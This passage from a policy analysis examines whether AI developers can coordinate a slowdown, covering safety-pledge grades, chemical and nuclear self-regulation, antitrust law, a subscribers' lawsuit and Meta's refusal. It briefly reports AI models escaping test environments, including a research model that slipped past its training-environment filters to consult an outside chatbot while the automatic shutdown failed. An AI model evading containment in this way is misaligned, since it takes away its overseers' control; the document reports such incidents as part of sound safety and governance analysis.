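| Meta | D+ | D | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | – | F | F |

The institute campaigns on the issue and organised the 2023 letter that called for a pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the graders share the institute's concerns about advanced AI, and that four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. Mistral, one of the four, objected that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards.

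A less worried panel might well have given higher grades, particularly for existential safety, where the experts were judging plans for systems that nobody has built. The claim that companies weakened their pledges depends much less on who is judging, and in Anthropic's case anyone can confirm it by comparing the two versions of the policy. Anthropic still ranked first overall after withdrawing its promise, which suggests that the other companies had promised or done little.

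### Promises without penalties in the chemical industry

The AI record covers only three years. Chemical companies made similar promises much earlier, under the Responsible Care programme that Askell and colleagues compared with the nuclear industry's scheme. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association set up Responsible Care in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices.

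The codes specified what companies had to do but not how much they had to achieve. For example, a company had to keep reducing waste, but it could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but never expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

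*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. The study used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. It gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size and type. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members in any given year after the programme began.

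King and Lenox found that firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and that members improved more slowly than non-members after joining. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm only with itself over time, but that test relied on only the few firms that joined or left during the period. They cautiously concluded that members had not improved faster than other firms and had possibly improved more slowly.

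King and Lenox argue that without penalties, a firm could join Responsible Care for the good name and then do little, and that membership acted as a "smoke screen" that made careless firms look careful and reduced outside pressure on them. Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. The programme may also have reduced accidents, which the study did not measure. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by almost half over the period, and the improvement sped up after 1990, mostly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have contributed to this by drawing attention to the firms outside it. If so, a coalition of AI developers might improve safety more among the holdouts than among its own members.

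### Why nuclear operators did better

American nuclear operators had a similar problem after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts to inspect its members' plants. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of the institute, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

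Bhopal hurt every chemical company much as Three Mile Island hurt every nuclear operator, so bad publicity does not explain the difference. But the nuclear operators had inspectors, while the chemical companies assessed themselves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the regulator that Askell and colleagues mentioned, backed up the inspectors, and Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored its peers therefore risked losing the plant's income.

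The nuclear operators also had the advantage of being fewer and, because of government regulation, competing less with one another. A utility that spent more on safety had little reason to fear losing customers to a rival. AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely and have no regulator of this kind.

By 2002, the chemical industry had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective schemes rely on outside campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, and often use third parties to check compliance.

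### What the kept promises had in common

Companies have most reliably kept promises that were fairly specific and not very burdensome. The best example in AI is the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that Anthropic's policy required at its third safety level. Anthropic introduced them in May 2025 without waiting for competitors, and says it developed better safeguards because of the policy. So a voluntary commitment can change what a company does. But Anthropic also describes the burden as reasonable, and it gave up its promise to pause before it had to find out how burdensome a pause would be.

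Promises that were expensive to keep lasted in the nuclear industry, where outsiders could discover and punish a breach. With only one success among so few cases, we can't tell which of its features was essential, but the chemical companies' experience suggests that shared reputation and peer pressure are not enough on their own.

The threat of legal penalties may already be affecting AI companies. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute observed that five companies had published fuller ones as American and European deadlines approached. Mistral does not fit this pattern, even though it is based in the EU. The early voluntary frameworks were models for these laws, so they may have done more to shape regulation than to restrain the companies that wrote them.

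King also found that successful schemes give members a forum for changing the rules. AI developers will need to change theirs, because nobody in 2023 could specify safeguards for the models of 2026. If they had to agree on changes together, no company could drop a promise on its own when the promise became hard to keep. They would also need a way to penalise members that broke the rules. The chemical association had little power to do this. King and Lenox attribute this partly to antitrust law, which often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

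## Does competition law allow rivals to slow down together?

American antitrust law may prohibit AI developers from agreeing to slow down together. It allows each developer to slow down alone and to share a good deal of safety information with the others. But a binding promise between competitors to develop AI more slowly looks much like the kind of agreement the law was written to stop.

### Two ways of judging an agreement

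Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se (in themselves), so once a plaintiff proves that the rivals agreed, the court does not consider their reasons.

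Agreements to restrict output usually belong to the per se group. If all the bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, customers pay more or go without, whatever the bakers' reasons. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a coordinated pause has the same form, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. Pacing is milder, but customers would still get new models later than they would under competition.

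Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output as a matter of law. Although the Court ruled against the NCAA, it made an exception in that case and applied the rule of reason, because college sport cannot exist unless the teams agree on some rules. AI developers would struggle to use this exception, since they already sell models without any such agreement.

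### Why a credible pause is the riskiest kind

The legal risk depends on how the coordination scheme is designed. Felstead considers one proposed by Alaga and Schuett, in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The risk is low if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, because a Section 1 case requires an agreement.

The risk is higher if each developer separately hires the same auditor and promises to pause when the auditor tells it to. The developers could then argue that they had made no promises to one another. Felstead finds this more defensible than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. A formal agreement to pause carries the most risk because the companies promise one another to cut supply.

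A coalition needs commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating, and each of these helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. For example, if two companies each promise to stop on 1 March provided the other signs too, a plaintiff has a signed document with a start date.

Even OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with and start assisting a careful rival that was close to AGI might have caused problems under competition law. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argues that OpenAI could have decided alone to stop competing, but the rival would presumably have had to consent to the assistance, which would have created an agreement between the two companies.

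Developers that only watch one another face less legal risk, since courts do not treat parallel behaviour alone as an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, watching is enough to sustain pacing, because each firm holds back for as long as it sees the other doing so. Real developers might manage something similar if each published evidence of its own pace. But they would have to settle on the same idea of "slow" without discussing it, and even a company and its own evaluators can disagree about whether its progress has doubled.

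### Does it help that the purpose is safety?

Courts may not be lenient with developers just because they want to prevent a catastrophe. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was beneficial, so the engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was too dangerous in their profession.

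A coalition to slow AI development would have to argue something similar, since its premise is that competition makes AI companies careless. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of opinions from unnamed antitrust experts, thinks the ruling arguably stops courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all. The contributor also fears that if safety could excuse a restraint on competition, companies would soon offer other social goals as excuses.

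The ruling leaves some room for safety. Customers want reliable products, so companies can present joint testing as a way to make better ones, which is an ordinary benefit under the rule of reason. This argument works well for exchanging jailbreaks but less well for a pause, because most of the people a pause would protect are not customers.

Felstead suggests that a court might be more charitable towards a monitored pause that follows a failed test, because the dangers of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. That is possible, but harm to outsiders does not distinguish AI from engineering, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The scale of the possible disaster is a better argument for treating AI differently, though a company's lawyers could not promise that a judge would accept it.

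### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei published the September essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs make a single claim under Section 1 and seek an injunction and triple damages on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers.

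The plaintiffs' evidence comes almost entirely from public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes their description of an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' endorsements as acceptance. They also allege that company representatives had been meeting regularly since July, and note that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed on 15 September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

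Amodei wrote that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. The plaintiffs use this as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin, and the plaintiffs use this as evidence of intent. This discourages a developer that wants to stay within the law, because asking for permission can become evidence against it.

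The plaintiffs call the alleged harm a quality-adjusted overcharge. Subscribers pay for the best available model and for steady improvements to it. If the companies agree to improve their models more slowly but charge the same price, subscribers get less for their money. The plaintiffs concede that the agreement has not yet affected any product, since development takes months, but argue that it has already changed the companies' incentives.

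The plaintiffs may also find it hard to prove an agreement to slow down. The executives' only definite commitments on 12 September concerned outside evaluators, not speed. METR's later finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before does not suggest much restraint either. Much could depend on what the companies discussed in the meetings the plaintiffs describe.

Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of replacing each company's own accountability with collective restraint. They do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Without government action, each company would have to slow down alone, which is the option that competitive pressure makes hardest.

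The companies had not responded to the complaint by the start of October. According to Levine, their responses were due in mid-October and the first case conference was set for 23 December.

### What legal risk does to a coalition

As an invented example, suppose 50 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a year's slowdown cost them 5% of what they paid for. Each subscriber has lost $12, so the total is $600 million, or $1.8 billion after tripling. Companies worth around a trillion dollars could pay that if they thought a slowdown was necessary. An injunction would hurt a coalition more, because it would end the agreement. The Justice Department can also prosecute per se violations as crimes, which gives executives a personal reason for caution.

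Legal risk also makes developers less willing to rely on one another. In the assurance game at the start of this discussion, slowing together was worth 3 to each developer, and each would slow only if it was more than 50% confident that the other would too. If an agreement brings an expected legal cost of 0.5, slowing together is worth only 2.5 and the required confidence rises to 67%. If the cost is 1, slowing together is worth no more than racing past a rival that has slowed, so a developer with any doubt about the other will race.

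A holdout bears none of this cost. Meta, which resisted the slowdown, is not a defendant.

The legal risk may already have discouraged cooperation less drastic than a joint slowdown. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only public models, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been part of the reason.

### Guidance, exemptions, talks and duties

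The proposed remedies differ most in whether customers could still sue:

| Remedy | What it would do | Could customers still sue over a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Explain how regulators would judge safety agreements | Yes |
| Narrow exemption | Remove or reduce liability for specified conduct | Only if the exemption did not cover it |
| Government-convened talks | Let officials mediate between rivals | Yes, unless a statute protected the participants |
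| Statutory duty | Require developers to stop at set danger thresholds | Not successfully, if they only did what the law required |

New guidance from regulators would be the quickest option. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their old guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked for public comments on new ones in February 2026, according to a submission published by the Mercatus Center, and were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead wants the new version to explain when regulators would judge a pause by the rule of reason. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan, which it would give in a business review letter.

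Neither guidance nor a letter would bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. A favourable letter might persuade a judge, but it would not have stopped the subscribers from suing.

Congress could give firmer protection, and Felstead suggests two existing laws as starting points. One, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, guarantees that courts judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. It can also limit damages to the actual loss, which would reduce them in the example above from $1.8 billion to $600 million. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would amend it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

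The second law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, already exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Congress could extend it to dangers from frontier models. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill in July with a narrow exemption for AI companies that share threat information. Such an exemption would help developers warn each other about attacks, but they would need a much broader one to agree on a pace of development.

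Amodei's proposed waiver lies in between. It would cover conversations that the government mediates or at least permits. Rivals could then discuss a safe pace, but they might still break the law by agreeing to keep to it. Official encouragement alone would not protect them. Congress has offered stronger protection before. The Defense Production Act gave companies a defence against antitrust claims if they joined a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment during the pandemic.

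Felstead considers a statutory duty the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring. A duty could also bind holdouts, while an exemption only permits willing companies to cooperate.

### The case against an exemption

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". They still propose a way to structure safety talks until the US government provides real leadership.

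Many people are suspicious of the request. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. That exemption would go well beyond the narrow waiver for conversations that Amodei had requested a month earlier.

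Opponents have a good argument from the history of other industries. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's contributors recalls that companies have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restricted competition. AI developers could have a selfish motive too, since a joint slowdown might save them billions on computing without any of them falling behind the others. Regulators would find it hard to tell this motive from real concern about safety, because a company with either motive would sign the same agreement.

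The charge that leading AI companies are building barriers against competitors is less convincing if they seek only an antitrust exemption. If they slow down and others do not, the others catch up. The leaders would gain a barrier only if they also obtained rules that held back smaller rivals. That may be why the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports. But a company that sincerely wanted a law to slow everyone might also want permission to coordinate until Congress passed one.

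Most of the Chamber's contributors opposed an exemption, while many welcomed guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't name them, so their views are weak evidence of what antitrust lawyers in general think. They still make a good practical objection, which is that AI changes quickly and agencies can withdraw outdated guidance more easily than Congress can repeal an outdated exemption. One contributor would skip both and regulate frontier models directly, arguing that the major developers have already shown they lack the incentive to keep people safe.

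In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. This is probably true of testing and sharing information. But without an exemption, developers that want to agree on speed need either a law that requires the slowdown or a willingness to defend the agreement in court.

Felstead does not want a general exemption either, and proposes a narrow one with conditions to stop companies from using it as cover for collusion. The opponents' best reply is that someone would have to enforce those conditions, and a regulator able to judge whether a slowdown was necessary for safety could probably order the slowdown itself.

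### How European law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition, and lists limits on technical development among its examples. But companies can try to justify any such agreement. They must show that it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves enough competition in place. European law therefore has no exact equivalent of the American per se category, in which courts refuse to hear a justification.

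Joint safety research could meet these conditions fairly easily. A slowdown would meet them less easily, because it deliberately delays technical progress. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI developers would say that their agreement, unlike the carmakers', protected the public. Even if Congress had exempted them, they would still have to persuade the Commission, because American law can't excuse an agreement that restricts competition in Europe.

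## What happens when a leading developer refuses?

Meta has no use for an antitrust exemption, because its chief executive doesn't want an agreement. On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's essay, Mark Zuckerberg wrote on X that every lab already had the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to train its models at a safe pace. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he cited the "significant liability" companies face if their models cause harm. He added that Meta had held back its AI agent, Muse, for several months to make it safe and secure, saying, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would."

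Customers are the other incentive. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," Zuckerberg wrote in the same post. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compares his position with that of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who thinks a company with an unsafe product should pause and fix it, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can".

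### The case for letting each company set its own pace

Zuckerberg has a point. An agent that can read people's messages and spend their money is worth little to them if they can't trust it, so a company that wants to sell agents has to make them do what users ask. Each company also knows its own faults best. If OpenAI's models keep escaping from test environments, OpenAI needs better test environments, and it isn't obvious why a company without that problem should wait. A common pace would be needlessly slow for some companies and too fast for others.

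A company that acts alone also doesn't need inspectors, a legal exemption or trust in its rivals, and it can't use another company's refusal as an excuse. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because competitors might not follow, but a company that took Zuckerberg's view seriously would not have had that reason.

Zuckerberg's August essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, looks forward to AI helping scientists cure diseases much sooner. He also thinks the biggest risk from AI is one entity gaining too much control, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). An agreement among a few leading companies on how fast everyone gets new models would give those companies more control, at least while it lasted.

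Constantin (2026) points out in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that these reasons closely match those of the subscribers who sued Meta's rivals. Microsoft did not publicly accept Amodei's proposal either. But Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, described the industry's change of mood as responsible, and even listed Zuckerberg among the leaders who now shared it.

### Where liability runs out

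Liability makes a company careful only up to the value of what it can lose, and nobody could enforce it after an accident that killed everyone. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company can't pay more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion. Spending $20 billion to remove the risk would therefore benefit the public but leave shareholders worse off on average.

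Courts are also slow. In August, Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of US states that it had misled consumers about harm to children and teenagers, according to *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Liability can be expensive even for Meta, but the settlement came long after the alleged harm began and equals about an eighth of the $145 billion that Meta plans to invest in computing this year. If the states were right, the case is also evidence against relying on customers, who kept using the products while the harm went on.

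Customers punish an agent that disobeys them, but they have less reason to object to one that obeys a criminal, since the harm falls on someone else. They also can't judge a model they have never used. The Hugging Face breach happened during internal testing, and Meta has reported similar escapes from its own test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). So Meta has at least some of the problem that it expects its rivals to solve for themselves.

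The delay to Muse is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because Meta still released new versions of its Muse Spark models in July, August and September. A company can delay an agent by several months without developing its models any more slowly. Zuckerberg has promised to devote most of Meta's computing power to serving people rather than to recursive self-improvement, which would restrain the company more if he kept his word. But a third of $145 billion is about $48 billion, which would pay for a great deal of research.

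### A refusal from the frontier

In the week of 13 October, Meta released two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Zuckerberg told the *Financial Times* that Meta had reached the frontier, and again rejected a coordinated slowdown. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models beat OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in coding and memory on Meta's own benchmarks. The testing firm Vals ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks.

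Forlini's article describes these releases as the end of any hope of pacing, and quotes an X user who wrote that "one defection breaks the entire strategy". But four weeks is too short a time for the refusal itself to have produced the new models. Meta had been catching up since the spring, as scores from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) show:

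| Date in 2026 | Highest score | Meta | Highest Chinese score listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July | 60 | 51 | 51 |
| 5 August | 61 | 54 | 57 |
| 2 September | 66 | 62 | 60 |

Scores for the same models rose by two or three points between August and September, so the gaps within each row mean more than the changes down a column. Meta's gap shrank from nine points to four in the eight weeks to 2 September, before Amodei published his proposal. Meta's September score came from a version available only to selected partners, and the version on general sale scored 61.

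### What the other companies did next

OpenAI stopped parts of its work three times this year:

| Period | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| From July, after the Hugging Face breach | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet | Jobs that OpenAI had checked and made safer, one by one |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and tests |
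| 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and tool use by the most capable models | ChatGPT and other public services |

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It had already slowed the release of Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

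The September pause began when a research model found a gap in the filters around its training environment and used it to consult an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI abandoned that run and planned a new one. By November it could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

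OpenAI began the September pause five days after Zuckerberg's post. So, contrary to the X user's theory, Meta's refusal did not make OpenAI abandon every precaution that would slow it down. But the pause fits Zuckerberg's account, because OpenAI was responding to a fault in its own systems and did not ask anyone else to stop.

The willing companies were not acting together in August either. Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require one if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as publicly diverging. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Chinese news site Qianlong, reported that Anthropic later moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. The article gives no source, so this claim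 needs confirmation before it counts as evidence of a slowdown.

Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing models. On 18 November Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks by Artificial Analysis's count. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 nine days earlier. Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then topped the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). After Meta's Muse reached the top of Apple's App Store in September, OpenAI also responded with a rival agent called Dots.

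### Did anyone slow down?

METR's latest measurements show no sign of a slowdown. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in November that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, was doubling every 3.6 months. The tasks mostly involve software.

This can't show whether the companies slowed relative to their own plans. Suppose they had all halved their pace in mid-September, with immediate effect on the models they sold. By METR's report two months later, a model that would have managed 24-hour tasks would have managed 20-hour ones. A difference that small could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation between models. In practice the effect would take longer to appear, because companies probably did much of the training for their November models before September.

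Changes in METR's methods can matter more than that. In January, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time since 2024 of 109 days with its old set of tasks and 89 days with a revised one. The November figure is about 110 days, so the pace looks unchanged compared with the first figure and slower compared with the second. The new tests also include harder and more open-ended tasks. Models remain weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and METR expects trends in such work to stay hard to establish.

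A company can also hold back and still move faster than it did last year. If AI would have let it triple its pace but it chose to double it instead, outsiders would see only the acceleration. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic was holding back.

OpenAI is the only one of the three with a well-documented delay. Its August and September pauses lasted about 25 days in total, less than a quarter of one doubling, and the first stopped only part of its training. The September pause may have held up more work than its length suggests, because it stopped OpenAI's most capable models from using tools. By then, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked.

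To settle the question, an evaluator would need to compare what happened with each company's schedule from before September, including the dates for its main training runs and releases. Even that would not show why a run was late, since a company might have delayed it for safety or because its chips had not arrived.

### How long a lead lasts

Forlini's article treats a joint slowdown as a weakest-link problem, in which one racing company undoes everyone else's restraint. But a company that is behind can't push the frontier forward until it catches up. How long that takes depends on how far behind it is and how much the coalition slows.

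Suppose the holdout is *L* months behind and keeps moving at full speed, while the coalition moves at a fraction *v* of that speed. After *t* months the holdout has made *t* months of progress and the coalition has made *vt*. The holdout draws level when *t* = *L* + *vt*, which gives

*t* = *L*/(1 − *v*).

A holdout six months behind a coalition at half speed therefore catches up in 6/0.5 = 12 months. With other numbers, the months until it catches up are:

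| Holdout's lag | Coalition slows by a tenth | By a quarter | By half | Coalition pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 months | 30 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 months | 60 | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| 12 months | 120 | 48 | 24 | 12 |

The coalition can make its lead last much longer by slowing only a little, but the total delay always equals the original lead. If a coalition with a six-month lead works at half speed, the holdout catches up in a year. The coalition makes six months of progress in that time, so it has delayed the frontier by six months. If it slows by only a tenth, the holdout takes 60 months to catch up and the coalition makes 54 months of progress, which is again a delay of six months. Once the holdout has caught up, it can push the frontier forward at full speed.

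One refusal therefore limits what a coalition can achieve but may not make it useless. The members can also choose when to use their lead. They might save it for a short pause before an especially dangerous step, such as letting AI run most of their research. The risk is that a rival catches up first, as Meta did over the summer.

A coalition would have had little lead over Meta. In September, Meta's publicly available model tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Artificial Analysis had tested by 10 July. That suggests Meta was about two months behind, a lead that a coalition working at half speed would have lost in four months. If Zuckerberg was right in October that Meta had reached the frontier, the lead was close to zero and the X user was roughly right too. The lead could be larger or smaller if unreleased models are counted.

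### When the holdout speeds up or slows down

The calculation assumes that the holdout's speed doesn't depend on what the coalition does. It probably does depend on it, in two opposite ways.

A company that is behind can learn from the leaders. It can study their products, read their research, or train its models on the outputs of theirs. Anthropic evidently worries about this, since it redacted evidence from METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers. Suppose a share *u* of the holdout's progress comes from the leaders' advances and slows down when they do. The holdout then moves at (1 − *u*) + *uv*, and catches up after

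*L*/[(1 − *u*)(1 − *v*)]

months. If half its progress comes from the leaders, a holdout six months behind a coalition at half speed needs 24 months instead of 12. A holdout that could only copy would never overtake.

This help would take time, because a copier could still learn from the leaders' earlier work. A pure copier six months behind would keep moving at full speed for six months, until it reached the level at which the coalition had slowed to half speed. The coalition would then be only three months of normal progress ahead, and both would continue at half speed.

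On the other hand, a slower coalition may lose customers, staff and investors to the holdout. Money can attract researchers quickly. In 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion in a deal that brought in Alexandr Wang of Scale AI to lead its superintelligence work, and it offered hundreds of millions of dollars to recruit researchers from OpenAI, Google, Apple and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). If such gains made the holdout a quarter faster, it would catch up in eight months instead of 12. If it doubled its speed by automating its research, it would catch up in four.

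The two effects can roughly cancel out. With a six-month lead and a coalition at half speed:

| What happens to the holdout | Months until it catches up | Delay to the frontier, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Its speed doesn't change | 12 | 6 |
| Half its progress depends on the leaders | 24 | 12 |
| New staff and money make it a quarter faster | 8 | 4 |
| Both | 13.7 | 6.9 |

Nobody knows how large either effect is. Customers may be slower to leave than the leaders fear. Amodei told a conference in September that companies were using only 5% or 10% of the value AI could provide even if it stopped improving. If so, a coalition could keep many customers for a while by making better use of its existing models. But researchers who want to build the world's most capable model would have less reason to stay.

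### Chinese open-weight developers

Nobody has yet offered Chinese developers an agreement on pace, since the second step of Amodei's plan covers companies in democratic countries. But if a coalition slowed down without them, they would have the same effect on it as a developer that had refused to join. Many of them also publish their models' weights.

Artificial Analysis' scores suggest they are only a few months behind. In July, Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had been one of the three leading models on 8 April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). The lag was therefore about three months. In September, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored one point less than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been available for at least eight weeks.

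If the lag is two or three months, a coalition at half speed would keep its lead for four to six months and delay the frontier by two or three. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. To get even one year from a three-month lead, three quarters of the Chinese developers' progress would have to come from the American leaders, or five sixths with a two-month lead. The companies' efforts to stop Chinese competitors from distilling their models suggest that the share is not negligible, but they don't come close to showing that it is that high.

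These estimates rest on a single index, and developers can train models to do well on the kind of test an index uses. They also predate GPT-6 Astra and the models American companies released in the autumn, which may have widened the gap. If the lag is six months, a coalition working at half speed would have a year before its rivals caught up, but it would end that year only six months behind where it would have been at full speed.

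A follower catching up is more serious if it publishes its model's weights. Meta keeps its best models closed, although it still publishes smaller ones such as Muse Glimmer, which Artificial Analysis (2026) rates as equal to GLM-5.2 in openness. If Meta overtook the coalition, there would be one more company at the frontier, but a government or court could still order it to withdraw a dangerous model. If a Chinese developer published the weights of a model at that level, anyone with enough computing power could run it and remove its safeguards, and nobody could withdraw it.

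## What could bring the unwilling in?

A coalition whose lead lasts only a few months would gain more by recruiting a holdout than by trying to stay ahead of it. The coalition can set an example the holdout wants to copy, put it at a disadvantage for staying out, or ask a government to make coordination mandatory for everyone.

### Leading by example

Amodei hopes that a careful company can improve its rivals' practices through what he calls a "race to the top". As he describes it, Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can use, and its good practices attract recruits. The companies that lose those recruits then adopt the practices to compete. Customers and journalists sometimes apply similar pressure.

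His evidence is mostly his recollection that rivals took an interest in a practice after recruits mentioned it, but he doesn't name a practice that any of them adopted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may get an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care.

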